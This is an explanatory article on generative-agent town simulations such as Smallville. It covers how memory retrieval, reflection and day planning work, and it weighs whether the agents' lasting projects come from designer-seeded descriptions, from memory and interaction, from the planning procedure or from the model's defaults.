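# Where the plans of simulated people come from in language-model societies

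## How a simulated character remembers, plans and acts

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Engineers train it on an enormous amount of human writing until it is good at predicting what comes next, and then usually train it further to follow instructions. The prompt is the text that a person or another program sends to the model. If the prompt describes a friendly pharmacist and a customer at the counter, the model will write a plausible greeting.

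Since 2023 researchers have used this ability to populate simulated towns with generative agents, which are simulated characters whose actions and speech come from a language model. The model works from a description of the character, its stored memories and its plans. These agents have thrown parties, run for office, taken up trades and spread religions. Some of these projects lasted for days of simulated time, and researchers disagree about where the projects came from.

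A language model alone could not keep a project going, because it retains nothing from one prompt to the next. Anything that happened to a character on Tuesday has to appear again in Wednesday's prompt. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) notes that in tutoring software, an agent without memory treats every interaction as an isolated event. Ordinary code has to carry the information between prompts. In the university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this code the harness. The harness builds each prompt, processes the answer, tracks the current state and calls the model again. Together, the harness and the model produce what looks like memory or planning in a simulated character.

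### Smallville

The best known of these towns is Smallville, which Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) filled with 25 agents in *Generative Agents*. It looks like a simple video game similar to The Sims, with houses, a cafe, a bar, a park, a college dormitory and a few shops. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, the model then used in ChatGPT, at a time when outside programmers could use GPT-4 only by invitation. Simulating two game days took several real days and cost thousands of dollars in model fees. The design still takes a lot of computation to run. Van Duijn and colleagues give their students a cafe with three agents and warn that even this is a computational challenge.

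Every resident starts as a one-paragraph character description. In his, John Lin is a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people. He lives with his wife Mei, a college professor, and their son Eddy, who studies music theory, and he likes to discuss local politics with his colleague Tom Moreno. The program splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each phrase as one of John's first memories, so the designers wrote everything he remembers when he gets up on the first morning.

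Park and colleagues explain in a footnote that when they write that an agent does something or goes somewhere, they are using shorthand. They compare their agents to animated Disney characters, whose behavior is meant to be believable, and say that this behavior does "not imply genuine agency". The same caution applies to "wants", "remembers" and "decides", which describe John Lin as they would describe a character in a film.

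### One turn of the loop

At each time step, the program runs every agent through the same loop. Park and colleagues illustrate it with a scene in which John is home early from work at 4:56 pm on 13 February.

The loop begins with perception. The server that runs the town notifies each agent of the characters and objects within a fixed visual range. For example, it notifies John's agent that Eddy is taking a short walk.

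The program then stores the observation as an ordinary sentence in John's memory stream, the time-stamped list of everything he has observed, concluded and planned. Most entries are dull. Park (2024), in the Stanford lecture *Architecting Generative Agents*, shows part of the stream of Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the cafe. It records that Maria is chatting with Klaus, that a chair is empty and, three times, that Giorgio is playing the piano.

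The program then retrieves memories from John's stream with two queries, one about his relationship with Eddy and one about what Eddy is doing. The model condenses the results into a few lines: Eddy is John's son, he has been working on a composition for his class, and he likes to walk in the garden when he is thinking about music.

The program puts these lines into a prompt together with the time, the observation and the agent summary (a short description of John that the program updates at intervals). The prompt ends with the question of whether John should react and, if so, how. In this case, the model's output is that John could ask Eddy about the composition. If the output had been no, John would have continued with his existing plan.

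Finally, John acts, and the program rewrites his plan from that minute onward. Because his reaction involves another character, the model writes a conversation, drawing on each speaker's memories in turn. For a solitary action, the model writes a sentence such as "Isabella Rodriguez is writing in her journal". Further prompts have the model choose a building, a room and an object for the action, and conventional game code walks the character there. If the action affects an object, the model also supplies the object's new state, for example changing the coffee machine from "off" to "brewing coffee". Nearby agents perceive the result, and the loop starts again.

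### Which memories reach the prompt

After a day or so, a memory stream is too long to paste into a prompt. GPT-3.5 could process only a limited amount of text at once, and irrelevant entries worsen a model's answers even when they fit. Summarizing the whole stream works badly. When Park and colleagues asked Isabella what she was passionate about, a summary of all her experiences led to a bland answer about collaborations and a clean cafe. When the prompt contained selected relevant memories instead, she gave a specific answer about making people feel welcome and planning events. The program therefore scores every memory and includes as many of the highest-scoring ones as fit in the prompt.

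The score has three parts. Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the memory is created. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as a 10, and the model rated cleaning a room 2 and asking a crush on a date 8. Relevance measures how similar the memory's subject is to the present situation. The program turns both texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings, and computes their cosine similarity.

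The three parts run on different scales, so the program rescales each across the agent's memories, making the lowest value 0 and the highest 1. Then it adds them up:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The general formula allows a separate weight for each part. Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1.

Recency falls slowly before rescaling. It is 0.995²⁴, or about 0.89, after 24 hours and about 0.79 after 48 hours. It would take almost six game days, three times the length of the Smallville run, to fall to one half. Rescaling widens these small differences. If an agent's least recently used memory was last used 48 hours ago and its most recently used memory was used just now, 0.79 becomes 0, 0.89 becomes 0.47 and 1 stays 1.

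The example of Ana, an invented baker, shows how this affects a character's aim. Ana has three memories, and her prompt has room for one. The first column of scores assumes that the program has not retrieved the painting plan since the start of the run. The second assumes that the program has just retrieved it because a customer remarked on the peeling walls.

| Ana's memory | Hours since last use | Importance | Similarity to the present situation | Score | Score after the customer's remark |
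|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to repaint the bakery | 48 | 6 | 0.4 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| She talked to a supplier about flour | 24 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| The oven is empty | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without the remark, the flour goes into the prompt and the painting stays out, but with it the painting comes first because retrieval has reset its clock. That also makes the painting more likely to come up next time, which would reset the clock again. LangChain, a software library for building on language models, has the same feature in its *time weighted retriever*, which counts time from the last access so that entries in frequent use stay "fresh". An aim that keeps coming up therefore stays available however long ago somebody wrote it down. Working on the aim also helps, since each step adds entries on the same subject. In Park's lecture, asking what Isabella is excited about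 brings up a party she is planning, along with her ordering decorations and researching ideas for it.

The strength of this effect depends on settings that a designer picks. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), which adapts the formula to agents that write software, gives recency a weight of 0.5, relevance 3 and importance 2. With those weights, Ana's memory about flour still scores higher than the one about painting after the customer's remark, by 4.2 to 4.0. Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, a version for social simulation, keeps the 0.995 but does not yet include relevance. van Duijn and colleagues have students add a fourth term that favors unpleasant memories. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use the basic scheme. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) reports growing interest in having the model compose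 a new memory for the situation instead of looking up an old one.

Retrieval only adds a sentence to the model's prompt, and what the model writes next determines whether the character acts on it.

### Reflections and plans

The memory stream contains reflections as well as perceptions. A reflection is a general statement that the model writes from an agent's recent memories, for instance that the student Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research. The program stores it as a memory and can retrieve it like any other. In Smallville, agents reflected two or three times per game day.

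A plan is a list of future actions, each with a place, a starting time and a duration. The model first outlines the day and later fills in the detail, down to steps of a few minutes. Plans also go into the memory stream, so a character's intentions for the afternoon compete for space in the prompt with its memories of the morning and its opinions of the neighbors.

### Supplied aims, derived steps and new aims

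Park and colleagues describe the social behavior in Smallville as "emergent rather than pre-programmed". That description covers two different things, as the example of Ana's bakery shows.

If the designers wrote in Ana's description that she wants to repaint the bakery, that is a supplied aim. During the run she buys paint, borrows a ladder from a neighbor and closes the shop on Monday to start painting. These actions are derived steps. They are emergent in the sense that nobody scripted them, but each serves the aim the designers gave her. If Ana then starts a petition on the third day against a new bypass, and the designers wrote nothing about a bypass, a petition or any interest of hers in local affairs, the petition is a new aim.

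To tell a derived step from a new aim, one has to read everything the designers supplied: the starting memories, the standing instructions in the prompts, and the descriptions of all the residents, including Ana. If the neighbor's description says he is campaigning against the bypass and he talks Ana into helping, the aim is new to her, but the designers gave it to him. Vague descriptions make the distinction harder to draw. If the designers had written that Ana "cares about her community", one reader would count the petition as a derived step and another as a new aim, and nothing else in the simulation could settle the question.

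An aim that is new to an agent may not be original, since the model's training text describes many petitions. van Duijn and colleagues warn of a "thin line between emergence and retrieval" in such simulations, meaning retrieval from the model's training rather than from an agent's memory stream. When agents settle on a norm, it is unclear whether the norm arose between them or the model had already learned it from human writing. The researchers also leave open how far any of these simulations is independent of its prompts and surrounding code.

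### Five proposed sources

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for where lasting projects come from. Some cover how an aim begins and others why it continues, so more than one can apply to the same party.

1. Memory and interaction: agents record what happens to them, recall it when it matters and tell one another about it, and projects grow out of this accumulated experience. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) states a version of this view when it describes agents with memory that "sustain goals across days".
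2. The character descriptions: the designers wrote the projects, or something very close to them, into the text that says who each agent is.
3. The planning procedure: the code demands a plan for the whole day and has the model break it into small steps, which gives any activity the look of a sustained commitment.
4. The model's habit of continuing a story: a model trained on human writing has met countless cafe owners and candidates for mayor, and it writes what such a character would be expected to do next.
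5. Built-in needs: an agent keeps up a project of its own only if something is at stake for it, so designers have to add quantities such as hunger or loneliness that prompt it to act when they run low.

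## The Valentine's Day party and the mayoral campaign: the case for memory and interaction

The best-known evidence that projects grow out of memory and conversation comes from two events in the original Smallville run. Isabella Rodriguez, who works at Hobbs Cafe, gave a Valentine's Day party, and Sam Moore ran for mayor. Other residents heard about both in conversation and passed the news on, and some of them came to the party. Park and colleagues write that a game developer who wants a party ordinarily has to script tens of characters by hand, while in Smallville telling one agent that she wanted to throw one was enough.

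"Generative Agents" describes its agents' social behavior as "emergent rather than pre-programmed", meaning that the agents exchanged information, formed relationships and coordinated with one another. On this account, a project develops between agents. One character has an intention and mentions it to another, who stores it in memory and retrieves it the next day, when there is something to do about it.

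### The party

The designers gave Isabella a seeded intention, an aim written into her starting memories, to plan a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe from 5 to 7 pm on 14 February.

Isabella then invited friends and customers whenever she ran into them, at the cafe or elsewhere. She gathered materials and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating. Maria Lopez, a student who is a regular customer and a close friend, came in during the decorating and agreed to help when Isabella asked. Maria's character description mentions a crush on Klaus Mueller, and that night she asked Klaus to come to the party with her, and he accepted. At 5 pm on Valentine's Day, five guests came to the cafe, including Maria and Klaus.

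Each step depended on a memory being in the prompt at the right moment. Isabella's intention had to be in the prompt when a customer walked in, and the invitation had to be in it when the program drew up the customer's plan for the 14th. *StanfordCS222 Lecture5*, a set of Stanford course slides, has sample entries from Isabella's memory stream that show her aim producing a series of related memories. She plans to decorate the cafe later in the afternoon, heads to the grocery store for party supplies, and reflects that she enjoys organizing events.

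Incomplete retrieval could produce odd answers. When asked about the party in an interview, Tom Moreno said he was not sure there was one, but he remembered that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, "if one is happening". His memory stream held both the conversation in which he heard about the party and the plan to talk politics there, but only the plan was included in the prompt.

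### The campaign

Sam's starting memories included his candidacy for mayor. He told Tom about it at the grocery store. When Tom asked why he was running, Sam said he had been involved in local politics for years and wanted to bring in new ideas. Later that day, Tom discussed Sam's chances with John Lin, who had heard the news from someone else. Park and colleagues report that the candidacy gradually became "the talk of the town", and that some residents supported Sam while others were undecided.

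News of Sam's candidacy spread more than any settled opinion about it. In the conversations that Park and colleagues print, Tom tells John that Sam has been working hard in the community, but tells Isabella that Sam is out of touch with it. John tells a user posing as a reporter that he, Tom and their neighbor Yuriko have all agreed to vote for Sam. Isabella knows that Sam is running but adds that he will make an announcement the next day, which she and Sam never discussed. The painter Rajiv Patel has heard about the candidacy but tells an interviewer that he has not been following the election closely.

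As Park and colleagues describe it, the campaign consisted of conversations. It is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting project than the party, for which Isabella bought supplies, decorated the cafe and got a friend to help.

### Who heard and who came

In interviews at the end of the two game days, the researchers asked all 25 agents whether they had heard of the party and whether they could name a candidate for mayor, and marked each answer yes or no. For each yes, the researchers searched the agent's memory stream for the conversation where it had learned the information.

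At the start, only Isabella knew about the party and only Sam knew about the candidacy. By the end, 13 agents knew about the party and 8 about the candidacy, including Isabella and Sam, and none of them had made the information up.

The check against the memory stream matters because agents can pass on false news as easily as true news. AI Digest keeps a log of language-model agents that tried to organize a real gathering in a park. On day 73, a human had to tell them that the lost sign-ups they all remembered did not exist. He thought one agent had invented the sign-ups and the others had copied the claim into their own memories.

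To measure relationships, Park and colleagues asked every agent whether it knew of each of the others, once at the beginning and once at the end. Two agents counted as acquainted if each knew of the other. Network density is the share of all possible pairs that are acquainted:

density = 2E / (V × (V − 1))

Here E is the number of acquainted pairs and V is the number of agents. Twenty-five agents make 300 possible pairs, so the rise in density from 0.167 to 0.74 means that the number of acquainted pairs rose from about 50 to 222. The average agent started with four acquaintances and finished with almost 18. Of 453 answers about knowing other agents, six were hallucinations.

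Some of these acquaintances remembered what they had talked about. Sam met the photographer Latoya Williams while walking in Johnson Park, and she mentioned a project she was taking pictures for. The next time he saw her, he asked how it was going.

Besides Isabella, 12 agents had heard about the party, but only five came. The researchers interviewed the other seven. Three cited conflicts, among them Rajiv, who was busy with an upcoming show. The remaining four said they were interested in the party but had made no plan to go that day. Remembering the party and being interested in it were evidently not enough for an agent to attend, because the party also had to be in the agent's plan for the day.

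### The links that could have failed

Park and colleagues argue that the party is notable even though the designers planted it, because many things could have gone wrong between the intention and the event. Isabella might never have acted on her intention, or might have forgotten to tell anyone. The guests might have forgotten the invitation, or remembered it and stayed at home.

Later experiments support this. *A Visualized Framework for Event Cooperation with Generative Agents* (2025) describes a test with eight small events, including a friends' dinner, an open mic comedy night and a philosophy lecture, each involving three to six agents running on GPT-4o. In the basic version, the researchers told every participant about the event. In the hard version, they told only the host, who had to invite the rest. GPT-4o mini graded the results from 1 to 10. The average grade fell from 7.44 in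 the basic version to 5.08 in the hard one, and the grade for being in the right place fell from 8.69 to 4.50. The grades are a model's judgments, but the large drop suggests that passing on an invitation is a real obstacle, even in groups far smaller than Smallville and with a stronger model than GPT-3.5.

*Infected Smallville* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replicated the original result by running the town again on GPT-4.1-mini. In three ordinary runs, an average of 12.67 agents knew about the party five minutes before it began, and an average of 7.33 guests attended, staying for about 80 minutes.

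They also ran an experiment that gives the best causal evidence for the memory account. Late on 13 February, they split each run into two copies with an identical past. In one copy, every agent read a newspaper article about a swine flu epidemic before bed, reflected on it and then planned the next day. In the other, the agents went straight to planning.

| Average of three runs | No article | Swine flu article |
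|---|---|---|
| Agents who knew about the party | 12.67 | 10.67 |
| Agents at the cafe during party hours, without Isabella | 7.33 | 1.33 |
| Runs in which Isabella postponed the party | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Nearly as many agents knew about the party as in the first run, so word of mouth does not explain the empty cafe. Maria planned to go in the first run, but in the run with the article she stayed at home to study physics. When the researchers tried an article about diabetes, which is not infectious, attendance stayed at seven, though they ran this test only once. The agents had the same descriptions and first day in both copies, and what they read on one evening largely decided whether the party went ahead.

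However, the experiment concerns what happens to an existing project, and even there retrieval is only part of the explanation. The program also keeps a short text on each agent's current situation. In the copy without the article, Isabella's text for 14 February describes her as looking forward to the party and still inviting customers. Van Duijn and colleagues use a similar description file in their classroom cafe and explain that it goes into every prompt and can include goals. A goal in such a file reaches the model whether or not retrieval selects it.

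The exact counts deserve less weight than the overall pattern. In the original program, the model answered yes or no when asked whether two agents should start talking. Choi and colleagues found that this answer was too sensitive to small changes in the prompt. They instead had the model give a score from 0 to 10 and turned it into a probability, so a 7 meant a 70 percent chance of a conversation. Since news travels only through conversations, a change like this can alter how many agents hear about a party.

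How far the news travels also depends on who knows whom. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) replaced the residents with two simple formulas fitted to decisions by the language model DeepSeek. One gives the chance that an agent passes on the invitation, which rises with the closeness of the relationship, and the other gives the chance that an agent who has heard about the party attends. When each of the 25 agents has about six acquaintances, an average of 11.4 hear about the party and 4.5 attend, close to the 13 and 5 in Smallville. About 7 hear of it when each agent has four acquaintances, about 19 when each has ten, and all 25 when everyone can talk to everyone.

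Itkin did not have Smallville's network and chose six as a plausible average number of connections per agent. The density figures suggest that the true average rose from four at the start to almost 18 at the end, so a fixed six is a rough stand-in. Even so, the model supports the claim that interaction spread word of the party. It also limits what we can conclude from the 13 and the 5, because two formulas come close to them without any reflections or daily plans, as long as one agent begins with an invitation to hand out. Those numbers measure how a project spread, and they would be the same whoever had thought of it.

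### What the designers had planted

In their abstract, Park and colleagues write that the agents started "with only a single user-specified notion", Isabella's wish to throw a party. Further on they name two things that the user had set, the party and Maria's crush on Klaus. In the description of the measurements they add that Sam's candidacy was in his memory from the beginning. The full list of seeds is therefore:

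- Isabella's party, complete with its place, date and hours
- Sam's candidacy for mayor
- Maria's crush on Klaus

The abstract's sentence about the party can fairly leave out the candidacy, which is a separate story. Leaving out Maria's crush is harder to justify, because the abstract lists agents asking each other out among the things that followed from the single notion of a party. In the case Park and colleagues describe, Maria asks out the person the designers had given her a crush on.

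Planting the place and the hours also saved Isabella a good deal of work, since she never had to choose them. The agents in AI Digest's log spent so long choosing a venue that on day 70 the human told them to pick a public park and concentrate on getting people to come.

John Lin's candidacy, by contrast, began with a user's instruction. Users of Smallville can talk to an agent in a role of their choice. They can question it as a reporter, or speak as its "inner voice", which makes the agent more likely to treat their words as a directive. Speaking as John's inner voice, one user told him, "You are going to run against Sam in the upcoming election." John decided to run and told his wife and son.

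An observer who did not know about the command could have convincingly attributed John's entry into the race to memory and conversation. John's description mentions that he likes discussing local politics with Tom, and the two had been talking about the election before John entered.

### Supplied aims and derived steps

The table below sorts these events, counting a user's command during the run as a supplied aim.

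| Event | Where it came from | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Isabella wants to hold a party | Her starting memories | Supplied aim |
| She invites people, gathers materials and decorates | Her intention to hold the party | Derived steps |
| Maria helps with the decorations | Isabella's request | Derived step |
| Maria asks Klaus to the party | The crush in her description and the news of the party | Derived step |
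| Five guests arrive at 5 pm | Invitations | Derived steps |
| Sam runs for mayor | His starting memories | Supplied aim |
| Sam tells Tom about it | His candidacy | Derived step |
| John runs for mayor | A user's command during the run | Supplied aim |
| John tells his wife and son | The command | Derived step |

Whether Isabella's party preparations were supplied or came from the model depends on the wording of her starting text. If it gives her only an intention to plan a party, the model has to come up with the guests and decorations. An added instruction to invite everybody would make the invitations part of the supplied aim. Park and colleagues describe the starting text as an intention and credit the agent architecture with spreading the word and decorating.

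No entry in the table is a new aim, but two smaller episodes come closer to being one. In the first, Tom and Isabella decided in conversation to discuss the election at the party, and Tom remembered this plan when he had lost track of the party itself. The plan is modest, though, and it combines the two projects that the designers had put into the town.

The second concerns Isabella's tastes. Other agents kept suggesting ideas for the party, such as a Shakespearean reading session or a professional networking event, and she rarely said no, although the ideas did not fit her character. Over time their interests shaped hers. When asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. This is what we would expect on the memory account, because a character would pick up interests from the people she talks to. Park and colleagues list it among the errors. They suspect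 that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, had made the agents too cooperative. If Isabella had founded a reading group after the party, that would have been a strong candidate for a new aim, but the only reported change was in what she said about herself.

Similarly, in the diabetes run, Isabella read the article and then planned to use the party to raise awareness of the disease. Nobody had asked her to, although the researchers had chosen the article and the party was already on her calendar.

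### How others retold the party

Many retellings omit that the designers gave Isabella the intention to host the party. AgentWiki, an online knowledge base, states that she decided to host it and that none of the behavior was scripted. The trade publication Future Commerce credits an agent with "setting a time and place for the party", though the designers had set both, and immediately afterwards quotes the passage in which Park and colleagues explain that they gave Isabella the intention. Among scholars, Choi and colleagues, who ran the town on their own machines, write in their summary of the original study that Isabella "decided to host" the party.

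Stanford HAI's own account, *computational agents exhibit believable humanlike behavior*, is more careful. It says the researchers "suggested to one character" that she plan a party, and that she then invited her friends and acquaintances.

A writer can also know about the seeds and still call the party emergent. The blog post *Stanford Smallville Virtual Town Part 2* (2026) lists Isabella's wish and Maria's crush as things the user set, and concludes that very little intervention produced a great deal of social behavior. Park and colleagues argue much the same. Their argument works for the invitations, the decorating and Maria's date, which came about as the agents met and talked, but not for the idea of having a party, which was in Isabella's memory before she met anyone.

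## The case that character descriptions supply the projects

Isabella's party drew most of the attention, but other residents of Smallville also had long-running projects, including a music composition and several research papers. A second explanation for these projects is that the designers wrote them in too, and that an agent that returns to the same work day after day is acting out its description. The program makes this easy by repeatedly including a paraphrase of the description in the model's prompts.

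### From description to agent summary

Most prompts contain the agent summary, not the semicolon-separated phrases that the program stored as the agent's first memories. To build the summary, the program searches the memory stream for the agent's core characteristics, its current daily occupation, and its feeling about its recent progress in life. Park and colleagues list these three searches in an appendix. The model condenses the memories that each search returns, and the program joins the results to the agent's name, age and traits.

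On the first morning, the searches can find little besides the starting memories, so the first summary depends on how much the designers wrote. LangChain's version of the system by Park and colleagues includes a sample character, Tommie, who is 25, anxious, talkative, fond of design and looking for a job. Tommie's first summary repeats the traits and adds almost nothing specific.

In Smallville, the summary opens the prompts for planning the day, deciding whether to react to something, writing each line of dialogue, and choosing where to go. Unlike an ordinary memory, anything in the summary is sure to appear in these prompts until the summary is next updated.

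### Eddy Lin's composition

Park and colleagues print the planning prompt for Eddy Lin, the music student. According to the summary at the top, Eddy is working on a composition project for his college class and wants to "dedicate more hours in the day" to it. Next come an account of the previous day and the start of a numbered plan for the model to complete. In the completed plan, Eddy composes from 1 pm to 5 pm. The model chose those hours and later broke them into smaller steps, but the prompt had already supplied the project and the wish to spend more time on it.

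The wish probably comes from the third search. Asking how somebody feels about his recent progress assumes that he is making progress on something, and in Eddy's case the obvious candidate was the composition.

Once Eddy starts composing, the program stores his work as a series of observations in his memory stream. He tells his father about the piece in the morning, and his father tells his mother. When his father asks about it again during Eddy's walk in the garden, Eddy answers that it is going well and that the walks give him inspiration. The next time the program searches for Eddy's current occupation, it can find both the original phrase and these newer entries about his composing. The new summary again describes him as composing, and the program includes it in the prompt for his next plan.

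Eddy keeps going back to his composition, he explains his walks by it, and his family knows all about it. All three come from a phrase about the composition, which the program repeats whenever he has to decide what to do or say. In a real student, they would be more or less separate signs of one underlying interest, and we would call him committed.

### The log of Mei Lin's first day

Readers can follow this route entry by entry in the researchers' online replay of Smallville. *Mei Lin*, the log for Eddy's mother, covers the first day of the run, 13 February, up to 8:58 pm. The designers wrote a short profile and thirteen starting memories for her.

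In the profile, Mei is teaching a philosophy course and working on her research paper. Her plan for the day has her starting on the paper at 3 pm. The program created this plan at midnight, before Mei had met anyone or done anything. It added the thirteen starting memories ninety seconds later, and none of them mentions a paper. The paper must therefore have come from the profile. In her final schedule, she spends three hours researching, outlining, writing, editing, formatting, proofreading and printing it.

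The agent even acted on what looks like an error in its profile. The profile has Mei helping "her two kids" with their schoolwork, although Eddy is the only child in her starting memories. That evening she helped her daughter with English homework, and the program stored this as something she had done.

The log also shows how the model builds support for a trait that the designers wrote. One of Mei's starting memories is that she is a professor who loves teaching. During the day the model repeatedly concluded, in reflections, that she was dedicated to teaching and helping her students. The program lists the memories that the model cited as evidence for each reflection. For one at 6:46 pm, it cited four: the designers' original sentence and three earlier reflections that each rest partly on it. Mei did spend part of the day advising students, so the conclusion has some basis in her conduct.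 Still, the designers' sentence is counted several times, and a reader who saw only the final reflection would think it was a lesson drawn from experience.

### Klaus's paper and Rajiv's show

The student Klaus Mueller is writing a research paper on gentrification in low-income communities. When Park and colleagues interviewed him, he mentioned the paper when asked who he was, what he did, what interested him and what he would be doing at ten that night. The reflection that he is dedicated to his research is based on observations of him reading and writing.

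Klaus's paper was probably in his description. In Mei's log, he is already discussing research papers with her on the first afternoon, and a topic as specific as gentrification is more likely to have come from a designer than from a few hours in the simulated town. If so, the observations his reflection is based on record Klaus doing what the designers had told the model he does.

The origin of Rajiv Patel's show, his excuse for missing Isabella's party, is less clear. The designers may have given him a show, or the model may have added one because a busy painter would plausibly have one coming up. The model made a similar addition when Yuriko described her neighbor Adam Smith as the economist who wrote *Wealth of Nations*. If the model made up the show, it would be a better candidate for a new aim than Klaus's paper, though an excuse in an interview is weak evidence of a project.

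### What a description leaves open

A defender of the memory account can accept all this and reply that a description supplies only a theme. In his summary, Eddy is working on a composition and exploring different musical styles. On the first morning in Mei's log, the piece is a hip hop track. By the evening he is exploring mathematical patterns in music and nature, and he has discussed working with Maria, Ayesha and another resident, Ryan Park. The style, the collaborators and the working hours all developed during the run, and without them Eddy would hardly have a project.

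Park and colleagues also expected the designers' text to lose some of its influence. They call the starting memories "initial starting points" and write that an agent's summary and behavior will evolve as it gains experience. The design allows this because the three searches cover the whole memory stream, so a new interest with enough entries could displace an old one. But an agent that spends its day acting on its description mostly produces new memories about the same things. Displacing an old interest therefore requires some outside influence, like the suggestions from other agents that gave Isabella an interest in literature.

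Mistakes can also prompt plans. After lunch the model credited Mei with keeping up to date on new medications, something John had told her about himself. Another error had a larger effect. One of Mei's starting memories is that Eddy has been a little rebellious lately, and she raised this with John early that morning. The model's summary of their conversation turned Eddy into "their neighbor's son". That evening the couple discussed how to support a "troubled neighbor", apparently the same invented person, and the model wrote Mei a reminder to offer the neighbors help with grocery shopping.

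Mei has not bought any groceries by the time the log ends. The shopping may count as a new aim under the definition used so far, because it appears nowhere in her profile or starting memories. It also seems to have grown out of a garbled version of something the designers wrote about her son.

### Agents without descriptions, and agents with someone else's

If agents' behavior comes mainly from their descriptions, agents without descriptions should all behave alike. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) tested this in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, using ten agents that had no personality or memories. The agents ran on a small version of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, and at the start they differed only in their names and their positions on an empty grid. At each step, an agent sent a message to any others nearby, rewrote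 a short summary of its situation, and either moved one square or stayed still.

The agents became less alike over time. On the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into sixteen personality types, nine of the ten agents came out as the same type at the start. After 100 steps there were five types, and the type those nine had shared was not among them. The agents had also begun to mention caves, hills, treasure and trees, none of which existed on the grid, and these inventions spread among agents close enough to exchange messages.

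Some of the divergence may be chance, because the model's settings made its answers partly random. Takata and colleagues report that the divergence varied with the spatial scale of the simulation, which suggests that interaction mattered too. The differences, however, were in wording, movement, emotional tone and questionnaire answers. A rumor of treasure that passes from agent to agent is a theme no designer supplied, but it would become an aim only if an agent went looking for the treasure.

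Agents still have a character when the description is removed. Nine of the agents started with the same type that earlier researchers had found for Llama 2 itself. According to *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), agents without an explicit persona, the usual term for a character description in this research, still act on default values inherited from training. These defaults can also influence agents that have a written persona. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) cites evidence that simulations often collapse toward an "average persona", with less variety among the agents than their descriptions suggest.

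A more recent experiment directly compares the influence of descriptions and memories. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, gave fifty agents different personas but no tasks or goals, and let them communicate through simulated social media. In a separate run, they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. For twenty ordinary agents, they then made hybrids that combined the authoritarian's persona with the ordinary agent's memories, and the reverse. Replacing either an agent's persona or its memories moved its scores on a set of personality measures about 60 percent of the way toward those of the agent they came from, with memories having slightly more effect.

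The two sources are hard to separate here, so this result is weaker evidence for the memory account than it seems. The authoritarian agent wrote its own memories while acting on its persona. As with Mei's love of teaching, a description can shape the memories and keep influencing behavior through them. All twenty comparisons also used the same authoritarian agent, and the balance between the two sources might differ for a less extreme character.

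Alisch and colleagues also ran their original world ten times from the same starting point, which bears on the claim that a description leaves an agent's partners open. In every run, broad early contact narrowed to a small number of lasting pairs. Pairs that formed in at least five of the ten runs were 2.7 times as common as chance would predict, even after the researchers accounted for differences in sociability. Something in the starting conditions therefore influenced who paired up, although nobody had assigned partners. Similarity of personality did not predict the lasting pairs. The emotions and traits that two agents expressed in their first two hours of contact were a better predictor. The repeated pairings appeared with only one combination of model and personas.

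Other researchers have removed or rewritten parts of the description. In the simulations of political polarization behind *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), removing the agents' private personas significantly changed the collective outcome, but removing the public biographies that other agents could read did not. In *Challenge of Realistic Personas in Social Network Simulations*, agents that kept their party labels but lost other parts of their personas began, in some versions, to form ties across party lines. An experiment cited in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* found that switching personas between prose and a bullet list could change how often agents cooperated by as much as 76 percentage points.

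These effects are large, but they concern opinions, ties and cooperation rather than long-running projects. Personality scores are an even weaker guide. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) reviews studies in which models' scores on personality questionnaires did not match their behavior. It also cites a finding that the story around a task explains several times more of an agent's behavior than its persona does, and that the persona effects that carry over between stories come from descriptions whose words map onto actions.

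That last finding fits Smallville well. Eddy's listed traits are friendly, outgoing and hospitable, which could affect how he does almost anything. But it is the phrase about a composition project that gives the model something for him to do at one in the afternoon. If a designer writes only traits, the agent has a manner and perhaps a theme, but the model still has to supply its activities.

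## The case that the planning procedure supplies the persistence

Even when a description names an activity, the model has to fit it into a believable day. Park and colleagues give the example of Klaus Mueller, a simulated student. If they gave the model his background and the time and asked what he should do at that moment, Klaus would eat lunch at 12 pm, again at 12:30 and again at 1, although each answer is reasonable on its own. They therefore had the model plan the whole day in advance. With a plan, Klaus reads over lunch at Hobbs Cafe at 12, works on his paper in the library at 1 and goes for a walk in the park at 3.

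The third explanation of lasting projects starts from this remedy. On this view, Eddy Lin composes all afternoon because the program put composing in his schedule and then followed it.

Klaus's lunches are slightly awkward evidence that the planning procedure supplies the persistence, because he kept eating lunch when he should have moved on. But an agent that is asked afresh each time what to do can also drop an activity too soon, and a plan guards against both failures.

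### How the program builds Eddy's afternoon

The program plans from the top down. Eddy's planning prompt opens with his agent summary and an account of the previous day, and ends with "1)". The model continues the list, dividing the day into five to eight blocks. Eddy's plan has seven, including classes from 10 am, then composing, then dinner at 5:30 pm.

The program stores this plan as a memory and then has the model split each block into pieces of an hour, and each of those into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. This is plan decomposition. For Eddy's composing block, the model wrote entries like these:

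| Level | Sample entries |
|---|---|
| Day | 1 pm to 5 pm: work on the new composition |
| Hour | 1 pm: brainstorm ideas; 4 pm: take a break, then review and polish the piece |
| Minutes | 4:00: eat a light snack; 4:05: take a short walk around the workspace; 4:50: clean up |

Only the top level of the plan exists in the morning. The program works out the small steps shortly before the agent needs them, because plans are likely to change.

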